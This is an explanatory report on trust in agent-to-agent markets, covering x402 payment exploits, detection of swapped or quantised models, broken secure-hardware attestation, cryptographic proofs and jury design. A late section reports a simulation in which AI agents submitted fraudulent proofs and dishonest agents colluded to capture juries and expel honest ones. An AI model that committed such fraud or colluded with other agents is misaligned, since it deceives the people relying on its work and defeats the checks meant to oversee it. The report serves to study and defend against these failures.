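| Goods | Can they be sold in pieces? |
|---|---|
| Photographs or records | Yes, because each batch is useful on its own |
| Text from a language model | Yes, though half an answer may be useless |
| GPU time for training | Yes, if the seller hands over the partly trained model at each step |
| A skill | Rarely, because half a skill usually doesn't work |
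| A single fact | No |

Splitting a delivery into small batches limits how much a buyer can take without paying under one identity, but a buyer can get around this by using many identities. If payment comes after delivery, the buyer could collect a different batch under each name without paying for any of them. Credit for newcomers has the same weakness. Regular trading partners can save on fees by running a tab, as with bilateral credit.

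### Data that the buyer hasn't seen

Buyers can't tell what data is worth to them until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general in 1962.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) suggests using a program as the buyer because, unlike a person, it can forget on request. In the paper's simulated market, the Information Bazaar, a buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with complete passages of text, each with a price. The buyer's agent reads the most relevant passages and pays for the ones it wants, and the rest are erased from its memory.

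The researchers stocked the market with passages from 725 papers about language models. Each question had one known "gold" passage that contained the answer. Agents that could read the passages bought only the gold one more often than agents that saw just the titles. The increase was about 18% with Llama 2, 17% with GPT-4 and 5% with GPT-3.5. In a larger test with Llama 2, inspection also led to better answers for the same money. Without inspection, answers stopped improving once agents had spent about $50 in the market's credits.

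GPT-3.5 tended to buy two rewordings of the same passage unless the researchers first had it simulate a debate about the purchase. Today's models would probably make this mistake less often.

The harder part is making sure the agent forgets what it has read. The Information Bazaar controls the buyers' agents and erases their memories, but in an open market, buyers run their own agents and can keep a copy of everything those agents read.

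*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both sides' agents inside secure hardware. A program there releases any agreement the agents reach and deletes everything if they don't reach one. In the paper's economic model, an inventor can then safely reveal an idea in full, provided it isn't worth more than the hardware can protect. The proposal also caps the agent's budget to limit the cost of its mistakes.

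This only helps if the seller's agent can tell that it is in a safe place. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about an invention, and scored how much they revealed from 0 to 1:

| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was in secure hardware | 0.45 |
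| The same statement and a check that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a check that failed | 0.09 |

On average, the models trusted an unverified statement almost as much as one backed by a check. All ten revealed less when the check failed, but three also revealed less when it passed, and GPT-4o's score fell by 71%. The checks were simulated, and the models may have had other reasons to reveal less. Still, it seems safer to have ordinary software verify the hardware's attestation and start the agent only if the attestation is valid.

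Even an agent that reliably forgets can misjudge what it reads. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that the agent may lack other information that affects the value of the goods. For instance, it could look through the bridge photographs without knowing that the person who labelled them had no training. The paper proposes recursive inspection, in which the agent can look into such questions before it decides.

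The decision to buy also reveals something about the goods. A buyer could send in a thousand agents, each with one narrow question, and learn a lot from which ones decided to buy.

### Service without payment on x402

An x402 facilitator can check a buyer's signed authorisation in milliseconds, but the blockchain transfer takes seconds or longer. To save time, some servers deliver after the check but before the transfer completes. The server's settings therefore help determine whether the buyer or the seller bears the risk.

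Two security analyses from May 2026 examined what can go wrong: Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, and Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. Most of the failures they found let a buyer get something for nothing:

| Cause | Measured effect | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps no record of payments it has accepted | 248 deliveries for one payment | Record each payment before delivering |
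| The signature covers the seller and the price, but not the item | A payment for one item unlocked another in 100 of 100 trials | Include the request in the signature |
| A shared web cache stores the paid reply | All 1,000 unpaid requests received it | Mark paid replies as not to be stored |
| Nothing reserves the buyer's money while a job runs | 98% of the service's value went unpaid | Lock the maximum price first and refund the rest |
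| The facilitator approves requests faster than it can settle them | 87% of the service's value went unpaid | Refuse requests that it can't settle |

The figures for repeated payments and web caches come from Li and colleagues, and the other three from Ling and colleagues.

The 248 deliveries were the worst result from sending 1,000 copies of a $0.001 payment at once to a server on a test network. On Base itself, using Coinbase's facilitator, Ling and colleagues sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds. In 6% of rounds, a single payment bought two deliveries, and no payment bought more than two.

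The most widespread weakness is probably that a buyer can pay for one item and receive another at the same price. None of Coinbase's four official software kits properly checked which item a payment was for, and 38% of the web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue listed several items at the same price. The damage is usually small because the seller still receives that price, but it is greater when the item the buyer receives is sold out or restricted to certain customers.

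The last two figures in the table come from an AI text service that charges by usage, up to a maximum that the buyer authorises. In one test, 50 simultaneous requests used 4.7 cents' worth of text against a maximum of one cent, and only four of them led to a payment, for a total of about a tenth of a cent. Ling and colleagues attribute the missing payments to usage exceeding the maximum. But one cent should have covered about ten average requests, so something else probably blocked some of the payments. Few sellers are exposed so far, since the researchers found only 39 catalogue entries with this kind of pricing, from eight sellers.

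Li and colleagues also modelled blockchains that sometimes drop a recent transaction. If this happens 5% of the time, a server that delivers immediately goes unpaid for up to 5.2% of requests. That figure mostly reflects the assumed 5% rate, and they saw no such reversals on the test network. Waiting for 12 more blocks before delivering almost eliminates the risk but takes about 25 seconds, which is a long time for a purchase worth less than a cent.

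A seller can lose money even if every payment arrives. Many language models do hidden "thinking" before they answer, and a seller who charges only for the visible answer can't recover that cost when a buyer asks questions that need a lot of it. Suppose that answers that look the same can cost the seller anything from *C*min = 1 cent to *C*max = $1. Whatever price *P* the seller sets,

(*P*/*C*min) × (*C*max/*P*) = *C*max/*C*min = 100.

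If requests cost between one cent and one dollar to serve, the best single price is ten cents, at which buyers pay ten times too much for the cheapest request and a tenth of the cost of the most expensive one. The seller could also charge for the reasoning the buyer can't see, but then the buyer would have to trust the seller's count of it.

Ling and colleagues built a set of defences that includes settling the bill at intervals while the answer is being written. None of 500 test attacks succeeded against these defences, which added about 28 milliseconds to a typical request. They don't prevent item swaps, because that would require changing what the buyer signs.

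### Payment without service

Buyers can also pay and get nothing. In the usual form of x402, anyone who holds a signed payment authorisation can submit it to the blockchain. Someone who sees it in transit, such as the operator of a web gateway, can submit it before the seller's facilitator does. The money still goes to the seller, but the facilitator's attempt fails and the server refuses to deliver. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a live server on a test network. The attacker gains nothing directly, so the attack is more useful for sabotage than for theft. The proposed fix is to let only the facilitator named in the signature submit the payment.

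The same thing can happen by accident. If a facilitator times out and reports a failure while the transfer is still in progress, the buyer may pay without the seller's records showing it.

Neither analysis tests the simplest fraud, in which a seller takes the money and sends nothing. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude fully malicious sellers, and Ling and colleagues consider only dishonest buyers and outsiders. This is a large gap for buyers in an open market, because x402 itself gives them no way to get their money back.

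### What the principal approved and what the wallet signed

Item swaps and stolen authorisations have a common cause: the wallet signs less than the principal approved. In some payment systems, such as Google's AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), the principal signs a mandate that states what the agent may buy, from whom and until when. But the contract that moves the money checks only the fields in the wallet's signature. You and colleagues call the difference the authority gap:

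gap = outcomes the signature allows − outcomes the mandate allows.

Suppose the firm approves $10 for one order of bridge photographs, to be paid through a particular facilitator before noon. An ordinary x402 signature fixes the seller, the amount and the deadline, but not the order or who may submit the payment. Some older methods fix less. With a plain token allowance, for instance, the facilitator can send the money to anyone, including itself.

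You et al. compared 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, using local copies of contract code from Base. They also sampled 26,653 authorised payments made on Base between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of them, anyone who held the signature could have submitted it.

That figure measures exposure, and the researchers did not look for actual abuse. Someone holding a signature can't redirect the money or change the amount, but can submit the payment early, delay it or present it for a different order at the same price. The median signature had only about five minutes left when somebody used it, though 0.6% had more than 30 days.

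Confusion between orders could be common. For 40% of payments in a subset of the data, the same buyer had authorised another payment of the same amount to the same seller at about the same time. A seller who checks only the amount and the recipient can't tell two such payments apart.

Every x402 signature contains a one-time number, which is normally random. You et al. show that replacing the random number with a hash of the mandate's terms ties the payment to one order. They also built MandateLock, a contract that restricts who can submit the payment. It receives the money, checks the mandate and forwards the payment to the seller in a single transaction. In their tests, it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates. A MandateLock payment costs about $0.0009 in fees (about 16% of the median payment in their sample), compared with $0.0007 (13%) for ordinary x402.

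Under MandateLock, the wallet's approval screen shows the contract's address instead of the seller's. The principal has to trust the software that turns the mandate into a signature, and a tricked agent can still get approval for a bad purchase. MandateLock also does not address delivery.

### Escrow and refunds

An escrow contract can't check the quality of the photographs a seller delivers, so it needs a rule for what happens to the money if the buyer doesn't respond. If the money goes back to the buyer, a dishonest buyer can get the photographs without paying by staying silent. If it goes to the seller, a dissatisfied buyer has to complain in time, and somebody has to decide whether the complaint is true.

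Ling and colleagues propose an escrow for usage-based prices that locks the maximum price, pays the seller the actual cost and refunds the rest. This protects the seller if the buyer runs out of money, but the buyer may still pay for bad work.

A buyer who wants a refund depends on whoever has to approve it. In the Coinbase escrow contract that some buyers on Base use, an operator named in the payment's terms must approve refunds. Even an immediate payment through this system costs about $0.0014 in fees, a quarter of the median payment in the sample studied by You and colleagues.

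### Binding payment to delivery

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, describe a protocol that makes it impossible for the seller to collect the money without giving the buyer the result. It relies on secure hardware and on an adaptor signature, a signature that is incomplete until somebody adds a secret number:

1. The buyer locks a deposit on the blockchain, which can cover many purchases. A program in secure hardware, called the vault, manages it.
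2. For each request, the vault sets the price aside and forwards the request to the seller.
3. The seller's own secure hardware does the job, picks a secret number *t* and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result and an incomplete signature that only *t* can complete.
4. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment on condition that the seller reveals *t*.
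5. The seller reveals *t* and receives the money, and the vault uses *t* to decrypt the result for the buyer.

The seller can't avoid the last step by claiming the money directly on the blockchain. To do so, it has to publish the completed signature, and in this type of signature

completed signature = incomplete signature + *t*.

The vault already has the incomplete signature, so it can find *t* by subtraction. If the seller never reveals *t*, it doesn't get paid.

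In tests of *A402*, a request took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds on average, including 0.2 seconds to simulate the service itself. The researchers calculate that 100 requests would cost $3.35 in blockchain fees, compared with $95.02 for x402. Those are prices on Ethereum's main network, but much x402 traffic runs on Base, where 100 payments cost about seven cents. *A402* would still save most of those seven cents, a small amount in dollars that matters because a typical payment is only half a cent.

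| Arrangement | Who can still lose | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays first | The buyer, up to the full price | Nothing extra |
| Seller delivers first | The seller, up to the full price | Nothing extra |
| Small batches | Whoever goes first, up to one batch | Goods that can be split, and low fees |
| Escrow | Either side, if the default rule or the judge gets it wrong | A contract and someone to settle disputes |
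| A402 | The buyer, if the result is poor | Secure hardware for the vault and the seller |

The guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can extract secrets from the hardware. *A402* explicitly leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The seller also has to run its service inside such hardware, whereas most x402 sellers today use ordinary web servers.

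The hardware can show that an approved program produced the result, but not that the result is worth the price. A402 works fairly well for the photographs if the buyer already knows the hash of the right file, because the approved program can check the hash before requesting payment. But the seller still gets paid if the labels in that file are wrong.

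## Checking that purchased computation was done

The engineering firm can check its photographs against a hash, but it has nothing similar for checking the GPU seller's work. It receives a trained model, which is a large file of numbers, and a bill for an hour on a particular chip. The seller might have used a cheaper chip or stopped the training after 20 minutes. Similarly, a company that sells answers from a large language model can quietly use a smaller one. If the firm hires several sellers to do the same job, one can wait for another's answer and copy it.

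People cheated in similar ways even when they weren't paid. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used volunteers' computers to search radio recordings for signs of alien civilisations, and ranked the volunteers by how much they processed. Some volunteers altered the software to report work it hadn't done. The project sent each piece of a recording to more than one computer and compared the results.

### Fake GPUs and swapped models

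In April 2024, io.net, a network on which people rent out their GPUs, was about to give tokens to its users. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. That count may be inaccurate, because critics had just accused the company of publishing unreliable data. The people connecting the fake GPUs wanted a share of the tokens rather than customers, and Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that some people were selling virtual GPUs for this purpose. A year later, machines on io.net had to keep passing proof-of-work tests to earn rewards.

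*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for swapped models at "shadow APIs". These unofficial services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the makers don't offer it. The study tested eight models at each of three popular services, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

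The program was right 96% of the time on services that the researchers had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the dishonest ones. In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers matched a stronger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. These would not have saved the seller money, so they may be mistakes by the seller or the program. A model could also pass and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services but scored only about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% on Google's own service.

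Poor service can also be unintentional. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed.

Cheating is harder to detect when the seller substitutes a quantised model, a copy that stores its numbers less precisely and so runs on cheaper hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined ways to detect this substitution. Programs that try to identify a model from its style did no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the original and the copy give the same name, and a seller can instruct any model to give a false one. A statistical comparison of many answers worked for some larger models, but failed when the seller used the quantised copy for only a fifth of requests.

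*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) can often detect such partial swaps if the auditor has a copy of the advertised model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest seller's settings can make all the answers a little more or less surprising, so the audit corrects for this and then counts the answers that still stand out. The table shows how often an audit of 200 ordinary requests would catch a seller that advertises the open model Qwen3.8-27B:

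| Model that replaces it | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (older), run by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (older), run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Each audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. The chance of a false alarm was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 honest services in the study. In the last two rows, though, the audit caught or missed the same older model depending on who ran it. Buyers also can't use this audit on closed models such as GPT-5, because they have no copy to compare with.

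### Why honest machines disagree

The obvious check is to run the job again and compare the results, but two honest machines often disagree. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

In the first sum, rounding removes each 0.4. A GPU splits long sums into parts and computes them at the same time. The order in which it adds the results depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny difference can change the model's choice, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

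Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model set to always pick the most likely word gave 80 different answers when sent the same question 1,000 times. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several companies and never got exactly the text that their own copy of the model produced. A buyer who compared hashes of the answers would therefore accuse nearly every honest seller of cheating. The buyer can instead accept small differences, which lets sellers cheat a little without being caught, or make every machine add numbers in the same order, which slows the work down.

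The main ways to check a seller's work are listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Method | What a pass shows | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test jobs | The seller did the tests properly | The price of the tests | The seller may recognise them |
| Activation fingerprints | The advertised model has processed this text | Little for the seller, but the buyer must run the model too | A different model may have written the text |
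| Attestation | An approved program ran on protected hardware | 3% to 15% of output | The machine's owner can break the protection |
| Repeating the work | Several sellers agree | 100% for each extra seller | One party may run all of them |
| Disputes narrowed to one step | Which of two sellers is wrong | About 200% to 350% | At least one seller must be honest |
| Cryptographic proofs | The seller did the stated calculation | Up to about 1,000 times the original work | The cost |

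### Test jobs and fingerprints

A buyer can mix jobs whose answers it already knows in with its real ones. If a seller skips a tenth of its jobs and can't tell which ones are tests, 20 tests have an 88% chance of including at least one skipped job, and 45 tests have a 99% chance. Like test queries before a purchase, these tests fail if the seller recognises them, and well-known exam questions are especially easy to recognise. An audit such as *API-TAIL* avoids this problem because it needs no known answers, so the buyer can use its ordinary requests.

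An activation fingerprint is a record of a model's internal calculations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the seller records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Rounding affects large values least, so they come out nearly the same on different machines running the same model. Each record is 258 bytes, and making it adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token. The buyer then runs the same model over the finished text and checks that the values are close enough to the seller's. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

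In tests, the method caught every swapped model and every secret change to the instructions, and it raised no false alarms across different chips. But the researchers set the limits for an acceptable difference after seeing these results, so they still need to test those limits on new data. The margin between the usual 16-bit models and quantised 8-bit ones was also small.

A seller can also write the text with a cheap model, then run the advertised model over it once and send the genuine fingerprint this produces. Karvonen and colleagues address this by having the buyer and seller agree in advance on the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. With these numbers fixed, over 98% of an honest seller's tokens match those the buyer's copy of the model would have chosen. This check distinguished 4-bit quantised models from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It costs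 the seller nothing extra, but the buyer still needs a copy of the model.

### Attestation and the 2025 attacks

Before sending a job, the buyer can check an attestation signed by the hardware. The same hardware encrypts the program's memory, which keeps the machine's owner from seeing the data (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). Cai and colleagues tested this protection with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip. The protection reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once.

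Two attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 broke the protection by letting someone with physical access to a server steal the keys that sign attestations. WireTap was disclosed on 30 September and TEE.fail on 28 October, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stole the keys with less than $1,000 of equipment that hobbyists can buy second-hand. They could then sign false statements that passed Intel's checks. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer while running the work on their own without any protection.

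Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their chips are meant to withstand, and Intel has indicated that no software update can fix the memory encryption. This is less serious in a large company's data centre, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. But in an open market, the buyer needs protection from the seller, who has physical access to the machines. The A402 payment protocol relies on the same kind of hardware, so a seller who breaks the hardware's security could collect payment without doing the work.

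Some networks now check that a chip is in a known data centre, or accept only listed chips. Intel also plans a system in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular chip. These measures should help, but they again make the market depend on somebody who decides which sellers to trust.

### Repeating the work and settling disputes

If the firm pays three sellers for the same job and accepts the majority's answer, it pays three times as much. It also has to stop sellers from copying each other. It can do this by having each seller first send a hash of its answer, its name and a secret random number, then reveal the answer only after all the hashes have arrived. A copier can't work out the answer from another seller's hash, and can't reuse the hash because it was made with the other seller's name.

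Giving the same job to three sellers and accepting the majority answer doesn't help if a Sybil operator runs several of the sellers. They can do the job once, or not at all, and share the answer. An operator that runs half of all sellers in the market has a majority in 50% of random groups of three, and one that runs 90% has a majority in 97%.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, show how to get the right answer with only one honest seller. For a training job, it works like this:

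1. Two sellers do the job and send hashes of their results. If the hashes match, the buyer accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both sellers send hashes of the model at, say, 20 points during training. A referee finds the first point at which these hashes differ.
3. Both sellers rerun the stretch just before that point and send hashes from 20 points within it. They repeat this until only one training step is left. For 8,000 steps, this takes three rounds.
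4. The referee compares hashes of each operation within that step and repeats only the first one on which the sellers disagree.

The buyer can be the referee, because repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The reruns add less than 6% to each seller's work.

This works only if honest sellers get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote versions of the common operations that always add in the same order. With these versions, running a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on A100 chips took 58% longer, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter one took 126% longer. With two sellers, the total is three to five times the ordinary cost. The real figure would probably be higher, because the software uses 32-bit numbers, while most AI work uses numbers with fewer bits, which chips can process faster. The software also supports only one GPU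 per seller.

If the same party runs both sellers, they can return the same wrong answer, and no dispute starts. Narrowing disputes reduces the number of honest sellers the buyer needs, but the buyer still has to find at least one.

### Cryptographic proofs

A seller can use a cryptographic proof to show that it did the agreed calculation, without relying on other sellers or special hardware. The seller first commits to the model by publishing a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It then writes the calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The buyer can check the proof in seconds, and a seller that did a different calculation has practically no chance of producing a valid one.

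Neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add up the results, so many of these proofs use a method called sumcheck. The seller states the total of a long sum. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the seller's reply reduces the problem to a sum half as long. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and if the total is false, the checker will almost certainly find a contradiction by the end.

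Producing the proof is the slow part, but it is rapidly getting faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to between 0.015 and 0.024 seconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip, and Sable doesn't yet hide the seller's model from the buyer. A third system, from the vendor Attestable, proves 53 tokens per second (about 0.019 seconds per token) with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on one H100.

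A single zkLLM proof can cover a whole 2,000-token answer and takes minutes to produce. Older estimates of the time are much higher. Ong and colleagues calculated 23 days because they assumed a separate proof for every token.

Even 53 tokens a second is expensive for a seller, because that is the speed for one request at a time and chips normally handle many at once. In the test by Cai and colleagues, an H100 generated about eight times as much text in total with 64 simultaneous requests as with one.

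Proofs of training take far longer. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, the engineering firm would wait about six weeks for proof of its one-hour job.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires less computation. The seller commits to all of the model's internal values but reveals only some of them for checking. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. However, the buyer has to assume that a different model would produce recognisably different values.

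### How large a deposit must be

Checks deter cheating only if a caught seller loses something, and a seller with a new name has little to lose except a deposit. Suppose a seller gains *g* by cheating on a job, and the buyer catches a cheat with probability *p*. The seller then keeps *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses the deposit *D* with probability *p*. Cheating doesn't pay if *pD* > (1 − *p*)*g*, which means

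*D* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the GPU seller saves $1 by skipping part of the work and the firm checks 5% of its jobs, the deposit must be more than 0.95/0.05 = $19. The deposit must be more than $99 if the firm checks 1% of jobs, and more than $1 if it checks half.

If a check misses some cheats, the deposit must be larger. *API-TAIL* caught 69% of cheats in one row of the table above. At that rate, checking 5% of jobs catches a cheat only 3.45% of the time, so the deposit must be more than $28.

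The rule also assumes that a caught seller has to give back the $1. If the seller keeps the money either way, the deposit must exceed *g*/*p*, or $20. A single $20 deposit can't cover many jobs, because a seller could cheat on 100 jobs, gain $100 and lose only $20. The market therefore needs a separate deposit for every unfinished job, unless escrow holds the payments until the checks are over.

An established seller also risks its reputation. If that reputation is worth *V* in future profits, the deposit can be smaller by *V*. Whitewashing (returning under a new identity) removes most of this benefit for sellers with short records. The deposit then has to provide the whole penalty, and the seller mustn't be able to withdraw it before the buyer has finished checking. A $19 deposit is more than seven months' revenue for the median regular seller on Base, so many small sellers couldn't afford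 it.

Honest sellers can lose their deposits too, through faulty checks or false accusations. If this happens with probability *q* per job, being honest costs *qD* on average, and the rule becomes

*D* > *g*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*).

With *p* at 5% and *q* at 1%, the deposit must exceed $23.75, and an honest seller loses about 24 cents per job on average, which is more than most x402 sellers charge. If honest sellers lose their deposits as often as cheats do, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

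### Matching the check to the risk

No single check suits every purchase, so Wang and colleagues propose three tiers, which the buyer and seller agree on before the job starts. For low-risk tasks, the buyer relies on the seller's reputation. For moderate-risk tasks, the buyer first sends small test queries. For private data or irreversible actions, the buyer demands strong evidence, such as an attestation and signed logs of every tool the seller used.

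A simulation tested the idea with buyers who needed one agent to make a poster and another to publish it. Some of the 100 agents were Sybil identities that exaggerated how well they matched the task, so they rose to the top of the search results. One group of buyers took the top result. The other sent test queries to candidates for the poster job, moved on to the next candidate if one failed, and required signed evidence for the publishing job.

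| Share of Sybil identities | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 2% | about 66% |
| 50% | lower still | about 40% |

The gap is large partly because the buyers without checks chose badly. If a fifth of the agents for each job are dishonest, a buyer who ignores the rankings and picks at random finds two honest ones 64% of the time, almost as good as the result with checks. If half are dishonest, random picks find two honest agents only 25% of the time, so the checks make a clearer difference.

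The simulation contains no real models and represents how well an agent suits a task as a single number, so it can't show how often real sellers would recognise the test queries. The design also assumes that nobody can forge an attestation without breaking the secure hardware. Chuang and colleagues did break such hardware, so the top tier is weakest against sellers who own their machines.

### Risks to hosts and to buyers' data

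Sellers of computing power also take risks. A GPU job is a stranger's program, and it might search the host's machine for passwords or use the machine's internet connection to attack someone else. Wang and colleagues recommend running each job in a sandbox and logging every call to an outside service.

A job can help someone commit a crime without leaving its sandbox. Guessing stolen passwords or writing thousands of scam messages takes only the computing power the buyer paid for. A host could inspect jobs before accepting them, but if a job runs in secure hardware, the encryption that protects an honest buyer's data can also hide a criminal's program.

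The computing power for sale may be stolen. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a 2024 attack linked to Meson Network, which pays people in tokens for supplying bandwidth and storage from their servers. The attack opened a huge number of connections but used little processing power, which makes it harder to notice than the more usual hijacking of servers to mine cryptocurrency. A buyer who unknowingly rents a hijacked server sends data to a machine that criminals control.

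Even if no intruder gets in, the owner of an ordinary machine can copy everything a job uses, including the firm's photographs and the finished model. The cryptographic proofs described above don't prevent this, because they can hide the seller's model from the buyer but not the buyer's data from the seller. Secure hardware is the main protection, but the 2025 attacks can defeat it. Even an honest host may have to hand over data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer.

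The same article points out a conflict between checking work and keeping data private. Running a job on several hosts can expose a wrong answer as long as one host is honest, but any dishonest host can leak the data. If the firm sends confidential photographs to three sellers to compare their results, all three can copy them.

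## Juries, validators and gatekeepers

Suppose the bridge photographs arrive with the right hash, and the seller has promised that trained inspectors labelled them. The engineering firm complains that a third of the labels are wrong. The seller replies that the disputed marks are stains, not cracks. No hash or cryptographic proof can settle this, because the disagreement is about the bridges, not the file. The same is true of a dispute over the quality of a research report. A person or agent has to examine the goods and decide, and may be careless or collude with one side.

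### Agents that police one another

A market could ask its own members to judge. Google DeepMind tested this in "AI Agents Can Self-Govern", a paper posted on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a system of 100 agents, most running on Google's Gemini 4 models, that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions.

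When the agents had no way to sanction one another, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, and invalid work piled up in the shared library. Agents that could sanction one another retracted every fraudulent proof tested, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. But when about half of the agents were dishonest and colluded, they could take control of the juries and have honest agents expelled. This was harder when jurors were independent or belonged to a designated "police" group than when they were ordinary members.

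The perfect record is probably due largely to the subject, because an honest juror can use software to check a Lean proof but has no such tool for a photograph of a stained bridge. There were also only five or six simulations per set of conditions on average, so rare failures may not have shown up. Controlling half of a system of 100 agents is hard only if membership is fixed, and in an open market one party can reach half by registering more identities.

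### The odds of a dishonest jury

If a share *d* of a large pool is dishonest and a market draws *n* jurors at random, the chance that most of them are dishonest is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *d*^*k* (1 − *d*)^(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*.

| Dishonest share of the pool | Jury of 5 | Jury of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
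| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

A larger jury greatly reduces the risk of a dishonest majority when 20% of the pool is dishonest, but not by much when 40% is. At 40%, it takes about 65 jurors to bring the risk down to 5%, which is far too many for a dispute over a $10 dataset. Once more than half of the pool is dishonest, a larger jury increases the risk.

These odds may explain why the DeepMind juries failed against a bloc of about half the agents. If 40% of agents are dishonest, juries have five members and every juror votes for their own side, honest accusers win 68% of their cases and dishonest ones win 32%. If both sides also bring accusations equally often, the bloc loses members faster than it removes opponents. Above 50%, the advantage reverses, and each honest agent the bloc expels makes the next jury easier for it to win.

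A smaller bloc can do damage if the rules let it make repeated accusations. With 20% of the pool, it has a 45% chance of holding a majority on at least one of ten five-member juries, and an 11% chance if each jury has 11 members. A market therefore needs to limit repeated accusations or charge for the ones that fail.

The formula also assumes that honest jurors are right. If each makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others, a jury of five reaches the wrong verdict in 0.9% of cases. If all five rely on the same faulty source, they are wrong together 10% of the time. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large majority can then reflect a single mistake. Jurors that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes, and reviewing only close votes would miss these cases.

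A jury's vote count can mislead if the system records technical errors as votes. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three AI models checking a supposed mathematical proof. Gemini and GPT rejected it on its merits. Claude returned a technical error, which the system stored as another rejection, so the record showed a unanimous verdict. The proof was wrong, and it is sensible for a library of proofs to reject whatever it can't check. In a market, however, the same rule would let a buyer avoid paying by knocking a few jurors offline.

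### Validators who copy

Jurors who do careful work will usually expect to be paid, and payment creates its own problems. The best evidence of these problems comes from Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for supplying AI services. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a small market for one kind of work, such as generating images, with up to 256 participants. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Of the new tokens the network mints, 41% go to the miners, 41% to the validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

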